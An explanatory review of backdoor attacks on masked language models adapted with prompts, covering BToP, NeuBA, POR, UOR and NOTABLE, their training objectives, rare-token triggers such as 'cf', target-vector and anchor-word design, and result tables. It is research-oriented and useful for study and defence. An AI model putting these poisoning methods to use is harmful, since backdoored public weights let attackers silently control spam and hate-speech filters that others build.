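# Backdoors in the mask-token output of language models adapted with prompts

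## Masked language models, prompts and backdoors

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict missing words in a text from the words on either side. A placeholder, the [MASK] token, marks each missing word. The best-known examples are BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, and RoBERTa, a later model of much the same design. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of text and computing, so most people download the finished weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) from a public site such as Hugging Face and adapt them to their own task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. One way to do this is to write a short prompt containing a [MASK] token and determine the class from the word the model predicts there.

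A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular word or phrase, the trigger, which makes it produce output that the attacker chose. In a model that people use through prompts, the obvious place to plant a backdoor is the output at the mask token, because every classifier built by prompting the model depends on that output. An attacker who publishes the backdoored weights can therefore gain control over classifiers they have never seen.

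### From a hidden word to a probability

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, and puts a special [CLS] token at the front. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through 12 layers in its smaller version and 24 in its larger one. In every layer, each position takes in information from all the others, to its left and to its right. The last layer produces one vector for each position, with 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. The vector at the [MASK] position is the mask vector, which the model uses to predict the missing word.

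The model is trained to recover a random 15 per cent of the tokens. Of these, 80 per cent are replaced with [MASK], 10 per cent are replaced with a random token and 10 per cent are left unchanged. Devlin and colleagues added the last two cases because they expected that users would never show the model a [MASK] token after pretraining, and they wanted to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and later use. Prompts remove much of this mismatch by including a [MASK] token in the user's task.

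To predict a word from the mask vector *h*, the model scores each word *w* in its vocabulary by the dot product *E_w · h*, where *E_w* is the word's output embedding, a vector of the same length as *h*. A softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Actual models first pass *h* through one more small learned layer, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows for BERT and *Few-shot Name Entity Recognition on StackOverflow* (2024) shows for prompt-based classification. The usual notation omits this layer, which makes little difference for security because the layer's only input is *h*, so anyone who fixes *h* also fixes every score.

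### How a template and a verbalizer make a classifier

Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze formally described an early version of the scheme in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020). The user supplies a template, which is fixed text with a [MASK] slot that goes around each input, and a verbalizer, which links words to classes. In the standard example, from *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020), the input is the film review "No reason to watch it." and the template adds "It was [MASK]." The label words are "great" for the positive class and "terrible" for the negative one. The classifier chooses the class whose word fits the blank better.

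A class may have several label words. If *V_y* is the set of label words for class *y*, and *V* is the whole vocabulary, then the probability of the class for an input *x* is the sum over its label words, in the form that Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, use:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} \mathrm{softmax}(E_w \cdot h) = \sum_{w \in V_y} \frac{\exp(E_w \cdot h)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(E_v \cdot h)}$$

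If "great" scores 3.0 and "terrible" scores 1.0, their exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7. A classifier that compares only these two words gives the positive class a probability of 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. If it instead normalises over the full vocabulary, and the exponentials of all the other words sum to 177, "great" gets 0.10 and "terrible" 0.014. The predicted class is the same either way, but the reported confidence differs. Both conventions are in use. The formula above normalises over the whole vocabulary, while Gao and colleagues and *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) normalise over the label words alone.

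The input text enters this formula only through *h*. If a trigger forces *h* to the same value whatever else the text contains, every score becomes constant, so the classifier returns the same class for all triggered inputs.

Gao and colleagues ran a small test of how label words affect such a classifier, using SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, with 16 labelled examples per class. Accuracy was 92.7 per cent with "great" and "terrible", and 91.5 per cent with "cat" and "dog", which have nothing to do with the task. Swapping the first pair, so that "terrible" stood for positive, lowered accuracy to 83.2 per cent, still slightly above the 81.4 per cent of a conventional classifier trained on the same examples. A few examples are therefore enough to give arbitrary words a new meaning, though pretraining already provides useful information about their ordinary meanings. With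 so little task data, the classifier's behaviour comes mostly from the downloaded weights, and users have little evidence of their own about how those weights behave.

### Three ways to adapt the weights

In conventional adaptation, or head fine-tuning, the user adds a new classifier (the head) that reads the vector at the [CLS] position instead of using the [MASK] token, and trains the head and the whole pretrained model together. The head starts from random numbers, and Gao and colleagues point out that it has 2,048 parameters for a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples.

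Prompt-based fine-tuning also trains all the pretrained weights, but it gets the answer from the model's prediction at [MASK], using the template and verbalizer. It adds no new parameters because it reuses the model's existing output embeddings.

Soft-prompt tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains only some extra vectors, which the model processes alongside the vectors of the real text and which need not correspond to any word. This is attractive because one stored copy of the model can serve many tasks, each with its own small prompt. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023), which studies attacks on such models and presents a defence, gives the share of trainable parameters as 0.01 per cent of the model for P-tuning, which adds vectors at the input, and 0.1 to 3 per cent for P-tuning v2, which adds them at every layer.

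| Method | Weights that change | Token that gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Head fine-tuning | All pretrained weights, plus a new classifier | [CLS] |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | All pretrained weights, nothing added | [MASK] |
| Soft-prompt tuning | Added prompt vectors only; pretrained weights frozen | Usually [MASK]; some versions add a classifier on [CLS] |

The term "prompt tuning" doesn't specify which weights were trained or which token the classifier uses. Some authors apply it to any method with a template, and some methods train soft prompts and the pretrained weights together. A reader needs to know both details to judge a claim that a "prompt-tuned" model is safe.

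### Who still classifies through [MASK]

Models like BERT are still widely used alongside large chatbots. They cost far less to run over large volumes of text, and *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) reports that they make up the majority of model downloads from Hugging Face. The most popular are older models such as the original BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 (2022). Developers also continue to release new ones, including *UltraBERT* (2026), which was designed for both classification and document retrieval.

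Most of these models probably end up with a conventional classification head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, presents a classifier on [CLS] as the BERT approach. But interest in using the [MASK] output has revived somewhat. Clavié and colleagues started with ModernBERT, an updated encoder trained on larger and more varied text, and trained it further on 20 million examples in which the answer was a single hidden token. After training on the full data of seven classification tasks, the resulting model averaged 84.67 per cent when it answered at [MASK], compared with 84.39 per cent for plain ModernBERT with a classification head.

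That gap is too small to mean much, and the first model also had the extra 20 million examples. The result does support the view that a modern encoder performs no worse when it answers at [MASK]. Older encoders do worse at this without task training. After the same preparation, RoBERTa-Large averaged 26.4 per cent on four tests for which it had seen no task examples, while ModernBERT averaged 47.8 per cent. Clavié and colleagues left few-shot learning, which is adaptation with only a few examples per class, to future work.

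More direct cases appeared in 2026, several of them about hate speech. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) classifies comments in Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters) with a multilingual BERT and the template "Ye hai [MASK]!" ("This is [MASK]!"). *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) uses the same template, with label words that include "muhabbat" (love) for harmless comments and "nafrat" (hatred) for toxic ones. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), on hate speech that avoids open slurs, uses a large language model to propose label words and keeps those whose probabilities differ most between categories.

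Classification through a [MASK] token is also used beyond BERT's relatives. Diffusion language models generate text by filling in many masked positions, and *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses two of them, LLaDA and Dream-7B, as classifiers by reading "yes" or "no" at a [MASK] token for each candidate label. Both models are much larger than BERT, and the main experiments on [MASK] backdoors predate them, so the findings may not apply to them unchanged.

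All of this is research, and it doesn't show how many commercial services classify text through [MASK]. It does indicate what people want such classifiers for. A moderation filter, for example, classifies text from strangers, some of whom want it to give the wrong answer.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to measure them

Attackers plant a backdoor by training a model towards two goals at once. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) writes the simplest version, for an attacker who knows the task, as

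$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,t)}\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x), t)$$

Here *f* is the model with weights *θ*, and *ℓ* measures how far an output is from the desired one. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs *x* with true labels *y*. The second trains it to assign all inputs *x̃* that contain the trigger to the attacker's class *t*. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Triggers are often rare tokens such as "cf", so ordinary users rarely activate the backdoor by accident.

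The two goals are measured by clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test reviews right and a trigger turns 855 of those 900 into errors, its clean accuracy is 90 per cent and the attack success rate, counted over the reviews it had classified correctly, is 95 per cent. Studies count success differently, so their attack success rates may not be comparable. High clean accuracy does not show that a model is free of backdoors, because the first term of the objective is there to preserve it.

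A working trigger does not prove that anyone tampered with the weights. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched an untouched RoBERTa-large for phrases that upset its predictions at [MASK]. They found strings like "Videos Loading Replay", which they trace to scraps of web-page code in the training text. On classifiers built from the model by prompt-based fine-tuning, their best set of these phrases had an average success rate of 49.9 per cent over six datasets, compared with 99.5 per cent for triggers they had planted. Accidental triggers are a weakness of the model and can do real damage, but they are less reliable than planted ones.

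### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what the defender knows. The relevant one for downloaded weights has three steps. First, the attacker trains a backdoor into a pretrained model and publishes it. Then a user downloads the weights and adapts them on clean data, with a template and label words that the user chooses. Later, the attacker or anyone else who knows the trigger inserts it into a text given to the finished classifier.

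Wei and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. An adversary uploads a model to Hugging Face and advertises it as good for spam detection, and a company builds its filter on it. The adversary then sends test messages to learn whether the filter carries the backdoor and which trigger helps spam get through, and adds that trigger to real spam. The adversary needs neither the company's training data nor any access to its systems beyond the ability to send it mail. Adding the trigger is much harder when outsiders cannot write any of the text that a classifier reads.

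Other attacks leave the published weights alone and target the prompt or the task data. In *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the user gives a few labelled examples to a dishonest service provider, which starts from clean weights and returns a backdoored prompt model. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) hides the backdoor in a ready-made soft prompt that other people load into a clean, frozen model. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) poisons the training data by adding a special prompt, which becomes the trigger, to some examples of one class while keeping their labels correct. Xie and colleagues refine this approach by planting the trigger prompt in the examples that look least typical of their class, a method they call contrastive shortcut injection. Inspecting the downloaded weights would reveal none of these attacks, so protection depends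 on knowing where prompts, training data and outsourced models come from.

A hobbyist would have enough compute and data to poison a pretrained model, because the attacker can start from a good public one. Wei and colleagues needed less than 25 minutes to poison RoBERTa-base on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and less than 70 minutes for RoBERTa-large. Xu and colleagues trained on 30,000 sentences of ordinary text, using each once.

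Publishing a backdoored model is no harder than making one. Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, which already held more than 60,000 models when Wei and colleagues wrote, too many for its operators to review one by one. Wei and colleagues tested two backdoored models that had been available there, each with six backdoors, from NeuBA, an earlier research project on such attacks. Their availability shows that a public hub can host backdoored weights, but not how often anyone has used such weights against a working service.

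Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the pretrained model and plain text but knows nothing about the user's task, data or finished classifier. Such an attacker has no class *t* to target, so the target has to be something that exists before any task does. The two candidates in the output at [MASK] are the mask vector itself and the word that the model predicts from it.

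## Backdoors that fix the mask vector

BToP (Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning), by Xu and colleagues, was the first attack on prompt-based classifiers through downloaded weights. They trained RoBERTa-large so that whenever one of six rare tokens appears in a text, the mask vector takes a fixed value they had picked in advance, called the target vector. The target vector then determines the answer of any classifier built on the mask vector, whatever its task.

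### From NeuBA to the mask token

BToP adapts NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack), which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) presented in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. Most earlier backdoors tied a trigger to a class, so the attacker had to know something about the user's task. People usually adapt a pretrained model *f*, which turns a text *x* into a vector, by training a small linear classifier *g* to turn that vector into a class. Once *g* is trained, an attacker who controls *f*(*x*) also controls the answer, *g*(*f*(*x*)). NeuBA therefore ties each trigger to a vector, which the user's training then connects with a class.

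They did this during extra pretraining on ordinary books, then fine-tuned the poisoned BERT and RoBERTa models for sentiment, toxicity and spam detection. For each class they reported the success rate of the best trigger, which ranged from 91.9 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on clean text stayed within 0.4 points of an unpoisoned model's.

Individual triggers could be much weaker. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tested the six triggers in a BERT model that the NeuBA team uploaded to Hugging Face. After fine-tuning, one trigger succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time, and the other five between 6.5 and 29.8 per cent. Shen, Ji and colleagues were promoting a competing attack, POR (predefined output representation), but their result fits the way NeuBA's own figures were compiled. An attacker who plants several triggers needs only one or two to keep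 working after fine-tuning.

POR usually fixes the vector at [CLS], the token that a conventional classification head uses. During poisoning, Shen and colleagues also train the outputs at all the other tokens to stay close to those of an untouched copy of the model, even when a trigger is present. Such a backdoor should have little effect on a classifier that answers at [MASK]. Xu and colleagues had to fix the mask vector instead to attack prompt-based classifiers reliably.

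### The joint objective

BToP continues the pretraining of a public model on plain text, using the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \mathcal{L}_B, \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\lVert h(x, t_i) - v_i \rVert_2$$

The first, *L_P*, is the ordinary masked-word loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting hidden words. The second, *L_B*, is the backdoor loss, the average straight-line distance between the mask vector *h*(*x*, *t_i*) and the trigger's target vector *v_i*. Here *h*(*x*, *t_i*) is the mask vector for sentence *x* after the attacker has inserted trigger *t_i*, *D* is a set of sentences with a word hidden in each, and *K* is the number of triggers.

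Take the sentence "The bridge opened in [MASK] after four years of work." The first loss trains the model to predict the year. If the attacker adds the trigger "cf", the second loss depends only on the distance between the mask vector and its target. Suppose vectors had two numbers, the target were (1, −1) and the mask vector were (0.4, 0.8). The distance would be √(0.6² + 1.8²), or about 1.9. Training drives this distance towards zero for every sentence that contains "cf", so the rest of the sentence stops affecting the mask vector.

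The masked-word loss preserves the model's normal behaviour. Without a term like this, the model would drift towards producing the target vector for clean text too, as Shen and colleagues note of their attack, POR. They prevent this by comparing the model with a frozen clean copy, while NeuBA and BToP continue normal pretraining. Wei and colleagues treat all three attacks as one family because each makes a poisoned model match a clean one on ordinary text and produce a preset vector on triggered text. NeuBA and POR measure the distance from the target with mean squared error and BToP uses a different measure, but both measures reach zero only when the output equals the target.

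### How the user's training supplies the label

Suppose a user downloads the poisoned weights and trains a sentiment classifier on 16 positive and 16 negative reviews, with the template "It was [MASK]." and the label words "good" and "bad". Training adjusts the weights until "good" scores higher for the mask vectors of positive reviews and "bad" scores higher for those of negative ones. The trained classifier assigns a label to every possible mask vector, including many that no training review produced, so the user has unknowingly given the target vector a label too.

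The attack works only if a triggered text still produces a vector near the target after prompt-based fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues expected it to, because this fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. The vector need not match the target exactly, because it can move some way without crossing the boundary between "good" and "bad".

The attacker also has to find out which label each trigger produces. An attacker with access to the finished classifier can do this with a few test inputs. Zhang and colleagues entered each trigger by itself and noted the predicted class. They also found that the class could change when they fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT again with a different random seed. If two companies build spam filters on the same poisoned weights, the same trigger could therefore make one filter mark messages as spam and the other mark them as harmless.

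Some of that variation comes from the new classifier in head fine-tuning, which starts with random weights, whereas a prompt-based classifier starts with output embeddings from the downloaded model. Before the user trains anything, an attacker who correctly guesses the label words could calculate which of them scores highest for a target vector, although training might change the result. Xu and colleagues instead planted several triggers and spread out the target vectors, so that different triggers would be likely to produce different labels.

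### Why the target vectors come in opposite pairs

A single trigger that always produces "good" can disguise a bad review but has no effect on a good one. The attacker therefore also wants a trigger that produces "bad", but doesn't know where the boundary between the two will be.

Shen and colleagues give a simple argument for using the opposite vector. A linear readout scores each class by taking the dot product of the mask vector with a fixed vector for that class. For example, the vector for "good" might be (3, 1) and the vector for "bad" might be (1, 0).

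- With the target vector *v* = (1, −1), "good" scores 3 − 1 = 2 and "bad" scores 1, so the answer is "good".
- With −*v* = (−1, 1), "good" scores −3 + 1 = −2 and "bad" scores −1, so the answer is "bad".

Reversing the vector changes the sign of every score, which reverses their order. This holds for any linear readout of this kind, provided the scores aren't tied. With more than two classes, the class that scores highest for *v* scores lowest for −*v*, so the two vectors always select different classes.

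Real classifiers usually add a bias to each score, a constant that does not depend on the input. In the example, "good" scores 1 higher than "bad" for *v* and 1 lower for −*v*. If the bias for "good" is 0.4 higher than the bias for "bad", these margins become 1.4 and −0.6, and the two triggers still give different answers. If it is 1.5 higher, the margins become 2.5 and 0.5, so both triggers give "good". In general, an opposite pair produces both labels only if the margin without the bias is larger than the difference between the biases. Shen and colleagues recognised this limit, and chose −*v* because it gets closest to reversing the scores when the attacker cannot change the classifier.

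RoBERTa is more complicated still because, in Hugging Face's code, its prediction head takes several steps to turn the mask vector into word scores. The head multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, adds a bias, applies the GELU function to each number, and normalises the result. It then computes a score for each word, including a bias for that word.

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, so opposite inputs do not give opposite outputs. For example, it turns 1 into about 0.84, or 0.34 + 0.5, and −1 into about −0.16, or 0.34 − 0.5. The outputs for any pair of opposite inputs can be split this way, into a part that stays the same and a part that changes sign. The unchanged part acts much like another bias. If it favours "good" strongly enough, *v* and −*v* will both produce "good". Normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers but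 does not generally restore the symmetry.

How much this affects BToP depends on where in the model the attacker fixes the vector. Xu and colleagues call it the output embedding at the mask token, but do not specify whether they take it before or after the GELU and normalisation steps. If they take it after those steps, only the word biases can break the symmetry, but if they take it before, the whole prediction head can. Either way, opposite vectors are a sensible choice for an attacker but don't guarantee that two triggers will give different labels.

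Xu and colleagues used three pairs of opposite target vectors. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and vectors from different pairs are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero. If both vectors in one pair produce the same label, another pair may still produce two different labels because it points in a different direction.

### Results on six datasets

Xu and colleagues took their 30,000 poisoning sentences from Wikipedia articles. The triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "qt", "pt" and "mt". Acting as the user, they then built classifiers by prompt-based fine-tuning, with 16 clean labelled examples per class for most tasks and 64 for the two hardest.

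They used four templates for each dataset. Two were plain-language templates, such as "It was [MASK]." for film reviews, placed before or after the text. The other two were just a [MASK] token before or after the text. The trigger always went at whichever end of the text was nearer to [MASK]. The table gives percentages averaged over the four templates.

| Task | Classes | Examples per class | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | Attack success rate |
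|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 2 | 64 | 85.9 | 83.8 | 99.7 |
| Fake news | 2 | 64 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 99.8 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 16 | 81.8 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 16 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 98.1 |
| SST film-review sentences | 2 | 16 | 85.5 | 88.9 | 99.9 |
| AG News topics | 4 | 16 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 100 |

Clean accuracy averaged 82.9 per cent across the six tasks with the poisoned model and 83.8 per cent with the unpoisoned one. The poisoned model did slightly worse on five tasks and better on the sixth. Differences of this size are common in few-shot training, and the unpoisoned model's accuracy on the fake-news task varied by about 7 points. A user would also normally have only the poisoned model's accuracy, and so could not tell that it should have been a point or two higher.

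Xu and colleagues measured attack success rates on texts that a classifier had got right. They tried all six triggers on each text and counted a success if any of them changed the answer. An attacker who can send several versions of a message can do the same, but the rates don't show how well each trigger works by itself. Shen and colleagues tested NeuBA and found that triggers in the same model can differ widely in effectiveness.

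The results show that six spread-out target vectors were enough to cover both labels on IMDB, whatever RoBERTa's prediction head does to the symmetry. If all six triggers had produced "good", they could not have changed the answer for any review that the classifier had correctly called good, which is about half of the reviews. If this had happened with just one of the four templates, the average could not have been much above 87.5 per cent, but it was 98.1 per cent.

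The perfect score on AG News shows that the attacker can make the model give any story the wrong topic, but not that the attacker can choose which one. The dataset has four topics, but two triggers that produce different topics are enough to change every correct answer. If one trigger always gives "sports" and another always gives "business", the first changes the correct answer for every story that isn't about sports, and the second does so for the sports stories. The attacker might still have no way to make the model answer "politics".

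The triggers probably do more than confuse the model as any odd word might. As part of their search for accidental triggers in unpoisoned models, Xu and colleagues inserted random three-word phrases, with three attempts per text, and changed between 4 and 21 per cent of correct answers, depending on the dataset. BToP reached 98 per cent or more with six attempts, but the extra attempts can hardly account for the difference.

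After fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues reduced the mask vectors to two dimensions and plotted those of texts with and without "cf". The two groups were clearly separate on all six datasets. This also suggests that the target vectors survive the user's training and that the classifier then gives each one a label.

All the BToP experiments used one model, RoBERTa-large, and single rare tokens as triggers. They show that the attack works very well in that setting, but are weaker evidence about other masked language models or about triggers made of common words, which would be harder for a filter to spot.

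### Target vectors that the attacker learns

Vectors set by hand may miss some labels, especially when a task has many labels. Shen and colleagues measured this for POR with two hand-made sets of vectors. With eight triggers, the better set reached 95 per cent of the classes on AG News, averaged over ten runs, but only 67.8 per cent on a dataset with nine classes.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, let training choose the vectors instead. They make one copy of a collection of texts for each trigger, insert that trigger throughout its copy, and keep one copy clean. They then train the model with a contrastive loss, which pulls the outputs for texts in the same copy together and pushes those for different copies apart:

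$$\mathcal{L}_{p} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here *z_i* is the output vector for text *i*, *P*(*i*) contains the other texts from the same copy, *A*(*i*) contains all the other texts, and *τ* is a constant, set to 0.5. Suppose *A*(*i*) holds one text from the same copy as *i*, whose vector has a dot product of 1 with *z_i*, and two from other copies, whose vectors have dot products of 0 with *z_i*. The fraction is *e*² / (*e*² + 2), or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If the dot products for the two texts from other copies fall to −1, the fraction rises to 0.96 and the loss drops to 0.04. The model can therefore lower its loss by giving each trigger its own tight cluster, far from the others. The cluster centres serve as the target vectors. A second loss keeps the outputs for clean text close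 to those of a clean model.

Du and colleagues also tried a version called UOR-G, which searches the 5,000 rarest words in the vocabulary for triggers that make the contrastive loss small. They insert each trigger into real texts from the task and take the most frequent answer as the class it produces. A trigger entered by itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' check, sometimes gave a different class than it did inside a text.

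For text classification, UOR fixes the vector at [CLS], not at [MASK]. Its published tests include prompts, but they compare UOR only with NeuBA and POR, not with BToP. The scores below are averages over 11 text-classification tasks on BERT. To score a task, Du and colleagues take the success rate of the best trigger for each class, counting zero if no trigger produces that class, and average these rates over the classes. A two-class task therefore scores 50 if every trigger works perfectly but they all produce the same class.

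| Attack | Head fine-tuning | P-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 22.8 | 15.1 | 17.2 |
| POR, better of two versions | 48.0 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| UOR | 68.8 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| UOR-G | 83.6 | 67.7 | 81.9 |

The learned vectors reached more classes under all three methods. Part of this lead may come from longer training, because Du and colleagues trained UOR for 15 passes over its poisoning data and the older attacks for only five. NeuBA also scored far below the results reported in its original paper, so the comparison probably understates what it can do.

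These figures don't show whether UOR or BToP works better against a classifier that answers at [MASK]. The two attacks fix different outputs, and the prompt methods in the table are not the prompt-based fine-tuning that Xu and colleagues tested. The contrastive loss doesn't depend on [CLS], so an attacker could presumably apply it to the mask vector, but UOR's results don't show how well that would work. This possibility matters when inspecting downloaded weights because learned target vectors may lack the regular pattern of 1s and −1s that BToP used.

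## Backdoors that fix the predicted word

An attacker can also target the word the model predicts from the mask vector. In *NOTABLE*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict certain words at [MASK] whenever a trigger is present. These anchor words, such as "good" and "yes", have ordinary meanings, so the attacker can partly predict how a trigger will affect a classifier that someone else builds later.

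### From random words to chosen words

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, had already planted a backdoor by changing the words that a model learns to predict. They inserted rare tokens into Wikipedia sentences, replaced the correct answer for each hidden word with a random word, and trained BERT on a mixture of these and ordinary sentences. After head fine-tuning on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, a trigger cut accuracy to 51.3 per cent, about chance level, but the attacker couldn't choose which label the classifier gave.

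Chen and colleagues also tried using the antonym of the hidden word as the answer, but the attack failed, with accuracy on triggered SST-2 sentences staying at 92.3 per cent. They suggest this is because antonyms appear in the same contexts, so a model represents them similarly. NOTABLE differs from both versions because its target words are the same in every triggered text, whatever the hidden word was.

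### The objective

NOTABLE minimises the sum of two losses. With the usual masked-word loss written out, this is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,\,z)} -\log p_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{(\tilde x,\,a)} -\log p_\theta(a \mid \tilde x)$$

Here *x* is an ordinary text with a [MASK] token, *z* is the word that belongs there, *x̃* is a text with a trigger, and *a* is an anchor word. The first sum preserves the model's normal predictions. The second is large when the model gives the anchor a low probability. A triggered text adds 3.9 to the loss if the anchor "good" has a probability of 0.02 at [MASK], but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

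Mei and colleagues poisoned their models with Yelp reviews and passages from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset. They inserted the trigger "cf" in the middle of 10 per cent of the texts and usually paired it with anchors with positive meanings. Negative anchors worked about as well. When they poisoned only 1 per cent of the texts, the attack still succeeded 81.1 to 98.6 per cent of the time on three tasks.

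### Where the anchor words come from

The attacker doesn't know which label words a user will choose, so NOTABLE uses 30 positive and 30 negative anchors. Five of each are words that people often use in prompts: "yes", "true", "good", "real" and "harmless", and "no", "false", "bad", "fake" and "hate". Three of these pairs are label words that Xu and colleagues had used to test BToP.

A search over the model's vocabulary supplies the other 25. It follows a method from Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, who wanted to find good label words automatically. The attacker collects mask vectors for labelled texts and trains a simple classifier to predict each text's class *y* from its mask vector *h*:

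$$p(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot \alpha_y + \beta_y)$$

The attacker then puts each word's output embedding *E_w* into this classifier in place of *h* and keeps the words that score highest for the class. A word is likely at [MASK] when its embedding points in much the same direction as the mask vector. The vector *α_y* captures the direction typical of class *y*, so the model tends to predict words aligned with it in texts of that class.

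Only some of the words match the sentiment of their list. The positive list has "admiration", "applause" and "happily", but also "clarinet", "parachute" and "horseback". The negative list has "disgusting" and "falsely", but also "instead" and "default". These words are useful to the attacker because of where their embeddings lie, and a person choosing label words would not pick most of them.

### Why a trigger carries over to other label words

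A trigger trained on "good" can also raise the score of "great", because both scores depend on the same mask vector. For a single anchor *a*, the loss falls fastest when the mask vector moves in the direction

$$E_a - \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid h)\, E_v$$

which points towards the anchor's embedding and away from the average embedding of the words that the model currently expects. Any word whose embedding has a positive dot product with this direction gains score as well.

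Related words often do. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) states the expectation that words which can replace each other should get similar scores from the output embedding. That alone would not help the attacker, though, because "bad" can replace "good" in most sentences too. Suppose the embeddings were:

- "good" (2, 3) and "great" (3, 2)
- "bad" (−2, 3) and "terrible" (−3, 2)

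Adding (0, 1) to the mask vector raises "good" and "bad" by 3 each. The blank looks more like a place for an adjective, but a classifier that compares "good" with "bad" gives the same answer as before. Adding (1, 0) raises "good" by 2 and "great" by 3, and lowers "bad" by 2 and "terrible" by 3. The training favours this second kind of change because the probability of "good" depends on its score relative to every other word in the vocabulary, including "bad", so "good" can't become very likely while "bad" scores just as high. A user who later chooses "great" and "terrible" gets "great" for every text with the trigger.

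Using many anchors should strengthen the effect. "Good", "yes", "applause" and "clarinet" have little in common in grammar or topic, so a mask vector that matches all of them must capture whatever positive quality their embeddings share.

The user's own training may also help the attack, because the classifier learns to give the positive label to mask vectors like those of positive reviews, and a triggered text produces a similar vector.

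### Results on six tasks

Mei and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned versions of BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, on clean data for six tasks. Two were sentiment tasks, and one was detecting toxic tweets. The other three were answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and judging whether one text follows from another (RTE and CB). In each cell below, the first percentage is for an unpoisoned model and the second is for a poisoned one.

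| Task | BERT, clean accuracy | BERT, attack success | DistilBERT, clean accuracy | DistilBERT, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.1 / 89.3 | 11.2 / 100 | 88.0 / 87.5 | 18.3 / 100 |
| IMDB | 88.8 / 89.0 | 18.5 / 100 | 88.1 / 88.0 | 11.3 / 98.9 |
| Twitter | 94.3 / 93.9 | 9.2 / 100 | 93.7 / 92.7 | 10.2 / 98.3 |
| BoolQ | 65.4 / 64.8 | 9.3 / 91.3 | 62.4 / 61.4 | 11.5 / 90.8 |
| RTE | 72.3 / 71.8 | 47.3 / 100 | 64.3 / 65.3 | 50.4 / 100 |
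| CB | 88.8 / 87.5 | 18.2 / 93.9 | 78.6 / 76.8 | 18.2 / 95.5 |

The attack succeeded between 90.8 and 100 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.8 points. An attack counted as successful only if the single trigger, "cf", produced the one wrong answer the attacker wanted. This is a harder test than BToP's, where any of six triggers could produce any wrong answer.

On RTE, "cf" appeared to succeed about half the time even in unpoisoned models, probably because these models often get the task wrong. The backdoor therefore had a smaller effect on RTE than on SST-2, although the attack success rate was 100 per cent on both.

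Most of these classifiers' training sets had between 2,490 and 10,000 examples, so the backdoor survived far more clean training than in most of the BToP tests, which were few-shot, with 16 examples per class. But the attacker's data resembled some of the users' data. Yelp reviews are close to film reviews, and SQuAD's questions about passages are fairly close to BoolQ's. Toxic tweets are further from both, so they give better evidence that the attack works on tasks the attacker did not foresee.

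### Testing the anchors

To find out which anchors mattered, Mei and colleagues poisoned BERT with each set separately. The users' label words were common ones throughout.

| Anchors used in poisoning | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five common words only | 99.0 | 98.5 | 70.1 |
| 25 searched words only | 100 | 67.8 | 95.5 |
| Both | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |

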